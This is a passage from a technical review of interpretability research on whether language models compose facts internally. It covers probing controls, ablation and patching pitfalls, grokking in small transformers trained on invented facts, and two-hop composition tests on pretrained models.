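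Hewitt and Liang tested probes of ELMo on a real task and a control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's higher control score shows that it can memorise far more, so its score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity.

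Selectivity also affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer partly because a probe can identify the word more easily there. Plots of probe accuracy by layer could mislead for the same reason.

Other researchers agree that probes need a baseline but dispute the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single label, although it can be a noun or a verb, so a probe does best by purely memorising labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one method looked like the least selective probe on a control task but the most selective on other tests. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description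 Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which penalises complicated probes directly.

A simpler safeguard for bridge entities is to test the probe on songs that were not in its training data, because it can't have memorised their singers. The logit lens avoids this problem because it trains no classifier. Patchscopes has a similar problem, because the model keeps computing after it receives the inserted state. If that state represents only the song, the model might look up the singer during the readout.

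### Information a model does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the information that probes can read. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this until no new probe did much better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. Because deleting any directions can make predictions worse, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

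Probes could recover both detailed part-of-speech labels (89.5% accuracy) and the starts of phrases (85.1%). Deleting the part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting random directions cut it to 56.5%. Deleting the phrase information barely changed accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

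This result concerns one prediction at one point in the network. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as in its training, deleting phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about a point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. Likewise, if a representation of Stevie Wonder has no effect at layer 20, the model may already have used it at layer 12.

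Deleting the information a probe finds tests whether that information affects the model's predictions, but the deletion removes only what linear probes can find, and it can also remove related information. To check for this unintended loss, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back. Performance recovered for most properties, but not fully for grammatical relations between words.

### Patches that open a new route

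An intervention shows how a model normally works only if it acts through a route the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can fail to meet this condition when researchers patch one direction within a component's activity rather than all of it.

Their toy network receives a number x and has three hidden units, with values x, 0 and x. It computes

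output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

In normal runs, only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit also varies with x but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect it but always stays at 0. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the patch had replaced its representation of x, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch changed the output by activating the second unit.

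Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside MLPs, because an MLP's output matrix maps many directions in the MLP's internal activity to zero. They found one in GPT-2 that seemed to encode the order of two names, but it was in an MLP that an earlier analysis had judged nearly irrelevant. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did encode the order and passed further tests.

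Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The test for an illusion deletes the part of a direction that has no effect on the next layer, then checks whether the patch still works. In the toy network, the third unit would also fail this test, since the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. Wu and colleagues add that the MLP patches in GPT-2 produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. For stored facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

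The reply weakens the evidence that these patches have misled anyone in practice, but the toy network still shows that a successful patch can work through a route the network does not normally use. The best safeguard in the exchange is to find a direction on many examples and test it on others. Patching a component's whole output, as in the logic circuits, avoids this problem because every copied value comes from a real run. The concern does apply to the Dallas experiment, which changed selected features. It is less serious there than for a trained direction because the researchers chose the California features for being active on the Oakland prompt, not for their effect on the answer.

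### Compensation after ablation

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than usual. Late MLPs that usually lower the answer's score also lowered it less. For most prompts and layers, ablation changed the score by less than the ablated layer's direct contribution.

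The compensation was only partial, and researchers can look for it by also measuring direct contributions or ablating the backup. But a small effect from ablating one component alone is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Layers also counteract each other without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer's output tends to reverse part of the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between the two was about −0.2, where −1 would mean complete reversal. They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing those that don't fit. If so, a probe may read a bridge entity or an answer that the next layer removes, which is another reason for caution about answers that appear unusually early.

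### Several circuits, and any algorithm

Finding a circuit that reproduces a behaviour doesn't show that it is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that worked perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches in the same network, with at least one for each algorithm.

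These networks are tiny and aren't transformers, and they had fewer explanations when they had to learn several functions at once. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales would have to show why. They also make the pragmatic point that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the network.

For multi-step inference, having several circuits is not a problem if they all include the intermediate result, but they might not. For example, one circuit can compute XOR from "A or B" and "not both", while another computes it from "A without B" and "B without A".

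A more general result concerns causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers define a map between hidden states and the algorithm's variables, swap a variable's value between runs, and check that the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, some map will match any algorithm to any network that meets five conditions:

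- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so its outputs agree with the algorithm's.

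Roughly, a hidden state that identifies the input contains enough information to calculate any variable in any algorithm. A complicated enough map can calculate the variable itself and then produce a hidden state that leads to the required output.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it or that it would work on new examples. Sutter and colleagues did learn maps for a task that involves working out which of two named people receives something. These maps matched an algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised language models, which couldn't do the task at all, but they failed when the test used names that the maps hadn't been trained on.

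The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, but they would miss anything the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. The interventions on two-hop questions and logic problems copied whole components or states, or changed linear directions, so the theorem doesn't undermine them.

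### A single direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a much broader claim than the circuit studies. (This is a different group from the one behind *A Implies B*.) They propose that one direction in a model's hidden states governs the balance between reasoning and memorisation. To find it at a given layer, they averaged the hidden state at the last token of each question and subtracted:

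r = mean state on reasoning questions − mean state on memory questions

Mathematical word problems counted as reasoning and factual questions as memory. GPT-4o sorted the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by scoring how much reasoning each one needed.

They then added a multiple of r to the hidden states, positive for reasoning questions and negative for memory questions, after tuning its size on separate examples. On the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% in Gemma 2 9B but only from 20.8% to 21.7% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by between 0.8 and 4.1 points. Pushing the hidden states in the opposite direction reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes details such as the numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. We would expect this if the models had memorised some of the original problems.

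The direction Hong and colleagues identify clearly affects performance, and it separates the two groups across subjects and languages. This doesn't show that it switches the model between two ways of computing an answer, because it might instead affect, for instance, how carefully the model writes out its working. Hong and colleagues also define memorisation as poor performance on altered versions of familiar problems, so their results don't show whether a model computes any particular intermediate result.

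*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested whether a direction that separates mathematical problems from factual questions survives further training. In Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction separated 200 of each with an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier using only the words of the questions was right 96% of the time, so the direction may largely reflect subject and vocabulary.

Nabi then recalculated the direction in a public version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The new direction separated the questions just as well, but its cosine similarity with the original averaged only 0.453, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a direction stays fixed through training. The two directions were still much more similar than random ones, which typically have a similarity of around 0.03 in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so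 the old direction might still separate the questions fairly well. Nabi ran no interventions, so it's also unknown whether the old direction would still change the model's answers.

### A lookup table that also represents the bridge

These problems can combine. Suppose a model has two separate parts. An early part takes "the singer of 'Superstition'" and writes a representation of Stevie Wonder into the hidden state. A later part stores complete answers in a table that maps the song title and the word "mother" directly to "Lula". No other part uses the representation of Stevie Wonder, so this is pattern reconstruction.

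In the table below, a model "passes" if the test gives the result we would expect from multi-step inference.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Passes | The table contains the answer |
| Probe for the singer on new songs | Passes | The model does represent the singer |
| Check that the singer appears in an earlier layer than the answer | Passes | The table acts later |
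| Check that accuracy is higher when the singer is easier to read | May pass | Famous songs may be both well represented and in the table |
| Patch in the whole hidden state from a question about "Thriller" | May pass | The state may also carry the song title, which selects another entry |
| Delete the information about the singer | Fails | The answer is still "Lula" |
| Swap only the singer | Fails | The answer is still "Lula" |

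Even the swap could mislead if a researcher trained a direction to change the answer for one pair of songs. The unused representation of the singer differs between the songs, like the first unit in the toy network. Training could combine this representation with a normally inactive direction that affects the output.

Ablation can also mislead if the model has a backup. Suppose a third part looks up the singer's mother, but only when the table gives no answer. Ablating the table would then leave the answer correct, and a researcher might conclude that the model normally combines the two facts, when the ablation shows only that it can. Questions outside the table would reveal that the original model, which has no backup, relies on the table, provided the researcher knew which answers the table contained.

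### Why a failed search is weak evidence

If a researcher looks for Stevie Wonder in the hidden states and finds nothing, the model may still represent him. The information may be at another token or layer, in a non-linear form, or spread over several components. For example, Wu and colleagues found that no single attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 gave any match for the order of two names, but the combined output of the heads did about 48% of the time.

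A researcher may also be looking for the wrong intermediate result. This could happen with the small transformer in *A Implies B*, which merged the expected steps. Failed interventions are also ambiguous, because a second copy of the bridge entity could preserve the answer after a researcher changes the first.

Failing to find an intermediate result is stronger evidence that a model doesn't compute one if the same method finds a similar result in a model known to compute it, or if several methods fail across all the layers and positions where the information could be. Making the search more flexible isn't enough, because a flexible enough map can find the expected variable in a random network.

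### What each kind of result rules out

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the intermediate result on new examples and does poorly on a control task | The probe merely memorised the labels | Whether the model uses the information |
| The intermediate result is readable before the answer | The model derived it from the finished answer, if the readout is equally sensitive to both | Whether the answer depends on it |
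| Deleting the information does more harm than deleting random directions | Later layers ignore everything that was deleted | Whether related information caused the harm |
| Ablating a component harms the answer | The component is irrelevant | Which step it performs, if any |
| Ablating a component does little harm | The model can't answer without it | Whether another component compensated |
| Patching a whole state changes the answer | The answer is independent of that state | Which information in the state mattered |
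| Swapping only the intermediate result gives the predicted new answer on new examples | The model can't use that representation to reach an answer | How much the normal answer depends on it, and whether the swap used an abnormal route |
| A circuit reproduces the behaviour | The behaviour needs the whole network | Whether other circuits work with different intermediate results |
| An unrestricted non-linear map matches an algorithm to the network | Almost nothing | Whether the network implements the algorithm |
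| One direction separates reasoning questions from memory questions | The model represents both groups identically | Whether they differ in computation or only in subject and wording |
| A search finds no intermediate result | A strong signal in the form and place searched | Other forms, places and intermediate results |

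## Models trained from scratch on known facts

Researchers can rarely prove that a pretrained model's training data didn't contain the answer to a test question. They can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch, only on facts they write, and holding out some combinations of those facts for testing. If the model correctly answers a question about a held-out combination, it can't be repeating a sentence from training. Making the facts random also leaves few regularities that the model could use as shortcuts. Researchers can save copies of the model throughout training to see when a mechanism forms and how the model produced its answers before that.

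### Composition long after memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch to study two-hop questions. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who surveyed 24 benchmarks.) They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random facts of the form "entity, relation, other entity". They call these 40,000 statements atomic facts. A two-hop fact chains two atomic facts and leaves out the bridge entity they share.

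The researchers trained the model on all the atomic facts and a random sample of the two-hop facts built from 95% of them. In-distribution test questions chain facts that the model saw in other chains during training, but not in the same combination. Out-of-distribution questions chain facts from the remaining 5%, which the model saw only individually.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model, which fitted the training set almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its accuracy on new in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2%. They kept training, and accuracy on these questions approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

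The logit lens and patching, applied to 300 training questions, revealed the circuit that had formed. Each question has three tokens: the first entity, the first relation and the second relation. Layers up to the fifth retrieve the first fact and store the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. Later layers combine it with the second relation to retrieve the answer.

In a copy of the model saved earlier in training, when it had only just fitted its training set, the bridge entity could already be read from the hidden state at layer 5, but replacing that state had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew as the model learned to answer new questions. So for a long time the model represented the bridge entity while mostly recalling memorised answers, like the hypothetical lookup table that also represents Stevie Wonder.

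Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the model has to store. In one of their settings, the training set had 7.2 two-hop facts for every atomic fact available for chaining. A model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 two-hop facts, whereas one that derives the two-hop facts from atomic facts needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000 in all. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty made the model generalise sooner. A higher ratio of two-hop to atomic facts had the same effect. At 18 to 1, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Enlarging the training set at a fixed ratio did not make the model generalise sooner.

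### Why comparison succeeded where composition failed

The circuit also explains the failure on out-of-distribution questions. The first hop still worked, since the bridge entity appeared at layer 5 as usual. But the upper layers had no copy of the second fact. The model had learned that fact as a plain statement, which needs only the lower layers, and nothing in training had required the upper layers to store it too.

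The same kind of model did better at comparing two entities. Each of 1,000 entities had a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and the model had to give the relation between two entities on one attribute, such as "younger". This time 10% of the atomic facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a comparison. The model again generalised late, but it also succeeded on comparisons that used those facts. It retrieved both values in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

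In comparison tasks, the model retrieves both facts in lower layers and then applies a rule to them, which fits the simplest form of the stage hypothesis. Composition can't work this way, so testing only one of these tasks could easily have led to the wrong general conclusion about transformers.

### Four kinds of two-hop question

Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution questions used set-aside facts for both hops, so the results don't show which hop is harder to generalise. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the hops separately. (This is not the Zhang group that studied patterns such as ABBA.) The data had the same structure as Wang and colleagues', with 38,000 atomic facts available for two-hop training and 2,000 that appeared only on their own. The model also had 8 layers, with 768 numbers in each hidden state.

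The entities were meaningless symbols, but familiar names make the design easier to follow. Suppose that these two facts each appear in two-hop training questions:

- The singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder.
- Stevie Wonder's birthplace is Saginaw.

And suppose that these two appear only as plain statements:

- The singer of "Isn't She Lovely" is Stevie Wonder.
- Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula.

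Together they give four test questions, none of which the model has seen. In the labels below, I stands for a fact from the first list and O for a fact from the second, and the first letter refers to the first hop.

| Type | Question | Answer | Accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | birthplace of the singer of "Superstition" | Saginaw | 100% |
| OI | birthplace of the singer of "Isn't She Lovely" | Saginaw | over 80% |
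| IO | mother of the singer of "Superstition" | Lula | near 0% |
| OO | mother of the singer of "Isn't She Lovely" | Lula | near 0% |

Accuracy rose first on II questions, then on OI questions, and stayed near zero on the other two types through 3.5 million training steps. The model could complete the plain statements of both facts behind an IO question and answer other two-hop questions about the same bridge entity, but it failed whenever the second fact had never served as a second hop.

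### Why the second hop decides

By layer 5, the bridge entity was readable with the logit lens at the position of the first relation. In later layers, the answer gradually replaced the second relation at the last position. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the layer-5 state at the first relation as the model's representation of the bridge entity, and tested whether it was the same regardless of which fact had produced it.

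In the example, the researchers would take the state for Stevie Wonder from the plain statement about "Isn't She Lovely" and insert it into the question about the birthplace of the singer of "Superstition". If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should still be Saginaw. An unchanged answer could also mean that the model doesn't use the state, so the researchers included two controls. Inserting random noise in the same place lowered accuracy. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so the model couldn't be getting the original answer from there.

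Early in training, few of these swaps preserved the answer. Swaps that used facts from two-hop training began to work as accuracy on II questions rose, and swaps that used the other facts began to work later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. This gives a good explanation of why models have little trouble with a new first hop. The lower layers come to represent Stevie Wonder in the same way whichever song leads to him, so the upper layers can retrieve any fact they store about him.

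A new second hop is different because training has never required the upper layers to look up that fact. When the model completes the plain statement about Stevie Wonder's mother, the lower layers look up Lula, and the upper layers only have to turn her representation into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive "Stevie Wonder" and "mother" and have to look up Lula from those.

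Two results support this account. For single facts, one fixed matrix could convert the layer-5 state into the final state almost perfectly, as expected if the upper layers only translate a finished answer. The fit was clearly worse for two-hop questions. The researchers also blocked attention over three layers at a time, from the relation to the entity in single facts and from the second relation to the first in two-hop questions. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts but cut two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

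Zhang and colleagues say the upper layers learned to map representations to outputs instead of reasoning over them. When the facts are random, this distinction is smaller than it sounds. The upper layers do apply relations in II and OI questions, but being able to look up other people's mothers isn't enough to work out that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula. The upper layers lack that fact in a form they can use, which is essentially Wang and colleagues' explanation.

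### Bringing the fact within reach

Experiments that change the suspected cause give better evidence. In one, Zhang and colleagues gave layers 6 to 8 extra training on the facts that had appeared only alone. They presented each fact as a pair of layer-5 states, such as one for Stevie Wonder and one for "mother". Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially, although the model still hadn't seen a two-hop question that used those facts. This training comes close to teaching the second hop directly, so the result reveals little about how a model might learn to generalise, but a failure would have cast doubt on the diagnosis.

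Their other repair, which doesn't target particular facts, was to give the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the signal passes through one block twice. The model can then look up the same facts on the second pass as on the first, provided the bridge entity leaves the first pass in roughly the form in which entities normally enter. Training produced this match, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 between the bridge entity's state at layer 5 and the same entity's layer-1 state when it appeared in the input, compared with about 0 in the standard model.

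The looped model reached 97% on IO questions and 84% on OO questions. An appendix reports only about 60% on OO questions, and looped models with more layers did better, so the size of the gain seems to depend on the set-up. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights in this way helped with out-of-distribution questions. Sharing weights makes the fact available to the late layers, whereas back-patching moves a late hidden state down to the layers where the fact is stored.

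Zhang and colleagues also tested the looped design on real facts. They extracted a dense network around 100 well-connected people from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about real entities, and trained new models on it. To discourage shortcuts, they allowed each answer to appear in at most a fifth of the questions with the same pair of relations. The GPT-type model scored 79% on IO questions and 66% on OO questions.

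A standard transformer can also close the gap if its training text changes. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an 8-layer model on a smaller world of 200 entities and 20 relations. They also presented every atomic fact in a second format, which used a placeholder token to move the relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The model then answered all chains of the set-aside facts correctly. Without the extra format, accuracy on those chains stayed near zero.

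Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of this training. When only the set-aside facts appeared in the new format, the model still failed on chains of those facts. When they removed all the two-hop training questions, it failed on every kind of new chain. They suggest that the shared format leads the model to process both sets of facts in the same way, so that what it learns about chaining one set carries over to the other. Their accuracy figures show that the gap isn't built into the transformer architecture, but not where the model stores the facts after this training.

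### Planning in grade-school mathematics

The steps in these experiments are lookups in a fixed order. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a task where the model must also decide which steps it needs. They generated school-style word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. Each quantity depended on others, the sentences came in random order, and the arithmetic was modulo 23 to keep the numbers small.

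The harder problems had at least 90 trillion solution templates, far more than a GPT-2 model with around 100 million parameters could memorise. No template appeared in both training and testing. The model trained on problems of up to 21 operations, and a 12-layer version solved about 84% of problems with 32 operations.

The model wrote out its arithmetic, but its choice of steps was latent. If a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y, the shortest solution never computes E. The model almost always wrote the shortest solution, without first writing a plan.

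Ye and colleagues looked for the plan by probing the model at the end of the question, before it had written anything. The probe was 99.6% accurate at identifying whether a named quantity was necessary for the answer on 21-operation problems, and 95.5% accurate on 32-operation ones. The same probe did much worse on a randomly initialised model. Another probe identified which quantities depended on which before the model had read the question, even for quantities not needed for the answer.

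The probe's mistakes usually matched the model's. In one test on the harder data, the researchers changed the question so that the model sometimes wrote an unneeded step in an otherwise correct solution. In about 76% to 83% of these cases, the probe had classified the quantity in that step as necessary.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has worked out the full list of necessary quantities before it starts to write, but their probe doesn't quite show this. To test a quantity, they append its name to the problem and read the last layer at the end of the name. The model can use the whole problem when it processes the name, so it may work out only then whether the quantity is necessary. The short solutions do show that the model can choose a necessary quantity for each step, and the first choice needs some planning before any arithmetic appears in the text. Without interventions, we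 can't tell how complete the plan is at that stage.

Depth affected accuracy more than size did. On 32-operation problems, a 4-layer model got 27% right, while a 16-layer model about half its size got 88%. When the researchers probed each layer, shallow layers identified the necessary quantities close to the one asked about, and deeper layers identified those further back. This suggests that the model traces dependencies backwards from the question, moving from shallow layers to deeper ones. Ye and colleagues caution that a single layer may carry out more than one such step.

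### Stepwise arithmetic and a shortcut

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 to solve chains of additions and subtractions, such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = b + 4", giving only the final result and no written working. Training problems had one to five steps. When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every five-step problem, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones.

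Patching showed that the model was computing intermediate results. The researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations, either keeping the result of the second equation the same or changing it, and then copied hidden states from the altered problem into the original. The copied states affected the answer at later steps too when the second result was different, but their effect faded from the third step onward when it was the same. The later steps therefore depended on the intermediate value, regardless of which numbers had produced it.

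The model did much worse when the researchers trained it on equations in shuffled order. It got only about 40% of five-step problems right, and its errors followed a pattern. With no variable after a minus sign, accuracy on these problems was around 90%, but with four such variables it was 2% or 3%. Lin and colleagues infer that the model had learned to chain the numbers without calculating the variables. Take this problem:

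a = 6 + 2, b = 10 − a, c = b + 4

The correct result is 6, because a is 8 and b is 2. A model that chains the numbers with the signs in front of them gets 6 + 2 + 10 + 4 = 22. This method gives the right answer when each variable comes first in its equation, so a test of only such problems would not detect it. The model trained on ordered equations varied only slightly when more of its variables followed a minus sign.

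Lin and colleagues regard even the ordered case as a kind of shortcut, because the model can always use the result of the previous step and never has to find where a variable came from. Their title therefore applies to both models. But unlike the second model, the first computes intermediate results and its answer depends on them, so it performs multi-step inference within a narrow format.

Ye and colleagues' problems also came in random order, but their model still handled them. One reason may be that it could write down each result before moving on. Another may be that Ye's training solutions named every necessary quantity in a workable order, so the model received feedback on each step, whereas Lin's model received feedback only on the final number. Neither study varied these two factors separately.

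### When training data favour steps

Intermediate steps add no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose that they help when training data are local, meaning that related things appear together in small, overlapping groups. For example, an encyclopedia's page on France gives its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages give both facts.

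The simplest case is a chain of three variables, A, B and C. The training data show A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the values of B

Suppose A, B and C form a chain of yes-or-no variables, and each matches the one before it 90% of the time. If A is yes, the probability that C is yes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues analyse a learner that fits its data while being pulled slightly towards equal probabilities. It has no examples of A with C, so its direct estimate is 0.5. If the pull lowers its 0.9 estimates to 0.8, going through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is closer to the true value of 0.82. They prove that the indirect estimate is less biased for any two variables in a chain that aren't neighbours.

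They then trained small transformers on samples from networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, holding out some strongly related pairs. Writing out intermediate variables made predictions for the held-out pairs more accurate if the training samples came from local neighbourhoods of the network. It gave no substantial benefit if each sample included nearly all the variables, and irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. For pairs that had appeared together in local training samples, direct prediction was already almost perfect, so learned associations were enough without intermediate steps.

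The two-hop experiments suggest why it matters that these steps were written out. Once the model writes the bridge entity, it becomes part of the input, so the lower layers can look up facts about it. If the entity stays latent, the model has to find the second fact in higher layers.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, treat locality as a matter of degree. On their account, a model learns to reason step by step if the next token depends on only a little of the preceding text, and relies on pattern recognition if that token depends on a lot of it. Their "pattern recognition" is broader than pattern reconstruction, since it includes any prediction from a long stretch of context.

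Suppose that only the last c tokens matter. Each written solution is then a path through a de Bruijn graph, in which every node is a run of c tokens and every edge adds one token and drops the oldest. A model that has learned the edges can join them into paths it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues prove that, if E is the number of edges and training paths are drawn at random, then on average

samples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths ≤ E / ε

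A graph can have far fewer edges than paths. With a vocabulary of 20 tokens and c = 3, their formulas allow a graph with at most 84,000 edges and more than six trillion paths. Together, the paths of length 7 or less include every edge, although the longest path has a length of at least 51. In their experiments, the number of samples transformers needed grew in proportion to the number of edges.

The model learned each edge from examples, so on this account step-by-step reasoning consists of short patterns that the model can recombine. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained model, to solve equations with different kinds of written working. It got 97% right when it restated the current equation after every operation. When it listed the operations without restating the equation, it got 59%, hardly better than the 56% it got with no working. But when the researchers inserted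 random operations into the working, the model that restated every equation did worse than the one that never restated them, because it tended to carry errors forward.

### How far small models speak for large ones

The small models show that a transformer can learn to compose facts in its hidden states, and can also learn to answer the same training questions by memorising them. Wang and colleagues found the same behaviour in the larger models they tried, except that these needed fewer training steps, and in models whose entity names had two tokens instead of one. But all their models were very small by current standards, and their data differ from ordinary text in ways that could matter more than size.

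The ratio of two-hop to atomic facts is one such difference. Zhang and colleagues trained with 7.2 two-hop facts for each atomic fact, and report a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a well-known set of multi-hop questions. With relatively few two-hop facts, training may do little to move models beyond memorising. But a fact appears in ordinary text in many wordings and positions, which might help as Venuto and Venuto's second format did.

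The studies of two-hop recall in pretrained models found that the second hop sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The results from small models suggest a plausible explanation, but a similar pattern doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same. Venuto and Venuto expect that larger models may spread the computation more widely, with less clearly separated stages. Hong and colleagues also found that small transformers trained on propositional logic solved the problems in a different order from Gemma and Mistral.

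A more direct test would compare facts in a pretrained model that had served as second hops in its training text with those that had not. Researchers would need access to that text, or they would have to add invented facts by fine-tuning.

Lin and colleagues gave three-step arithmetic problems to four large models from 2024 and asked for the answer without writing out any steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of equations with a variable after the minus sign rose from zero to two. It did better on nine-step problems with no such variables than on these three-step ones. Chaining the numbers would explain this, but the researchers didn't look inside the large models, which may find such subtractions harder for another reason.

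Nadgir and colleagues tested whether larger models' written reasoning is local by letting Qwen3-14B attend only to the prompt and its most recent tokens. The model kept 75% of its normal accuracy with a window of 70 tokens on GSM8K and 400 on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Correct solutions ran to roughly 1,000 and 4,000 tokens or more, respectively. With the same number of earlier tokens chosen at random instead, the model kept 0% and 2% of its normal accuracy. Recent text matters most for these problems, as the theory requires, but the result doesn't show that the model learned to reason because its training data were local.

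## Two-hop questions built to rule out memorised answers

Small models trained on invented worlds can't show how well large pretrained models combine facts, but researchers can ask a large model questions whose answers it is unlikely to have stored. The model has to answer immediately, without written working, so any intermediate result must stay in its hidden states. Researchers check only the answers, so these tests can show that a model combines two facts but not where in the network it does so.

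### Counting only the questions that test composition

A wrong answer to a two-hop question may only mean that the model doesn't know one of the facts. Researchers therefore also ask about each fact separately, keep the questions for which the model knows both, and calculate

composition rate = kept questions answered correctly / kept questions

Researchers also have to account for correct guesses. Suppose the questions ask for the official language of the country where a named person was born. A model that ignores the person and always answers "English" will often be right. To see how often, a researcher can remove the person and the birthplace, ask only for "the official language of the country", and compare the model's guess with the correct answers to the original questions.

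Suppose a model can recall both facts for 80 of 100 questions. It answers 32 of those 80 correctly, along with 5 of the other 20. Its raw accuracy is 37%, and its composition rate is 32/80, or 40%. But when given only the second relation, it still produces the correct answer in 20 of the 80 cases, or 25%. If all 20 are among its 32 correct answers, removing them leaves 12 correct out of 60, and the rate falls to 20%. This is a cautious estimate, because the model may have composed the facts in some of those 20 cases.

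The model also answered 5 of the other 20 questions (25%) correctly despite missing at least one of the facts needed, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that it combined the two facts.

### Keeping the first and last items apart

Even after guessable questions are removed, a model may still have memorised a direct link from a particular person to the answer. Researchers therefore began to drop every question whose first and last items might have appeared together in training text. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" would probably fail this check. A question about which city hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an actor was born is more likely to pass.

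When researchers applied this filter in November 2024, the best models had a composition rate of about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Although those models are now two years old, the gap is a good reason to distrust any single average for "two-hop reasoning".

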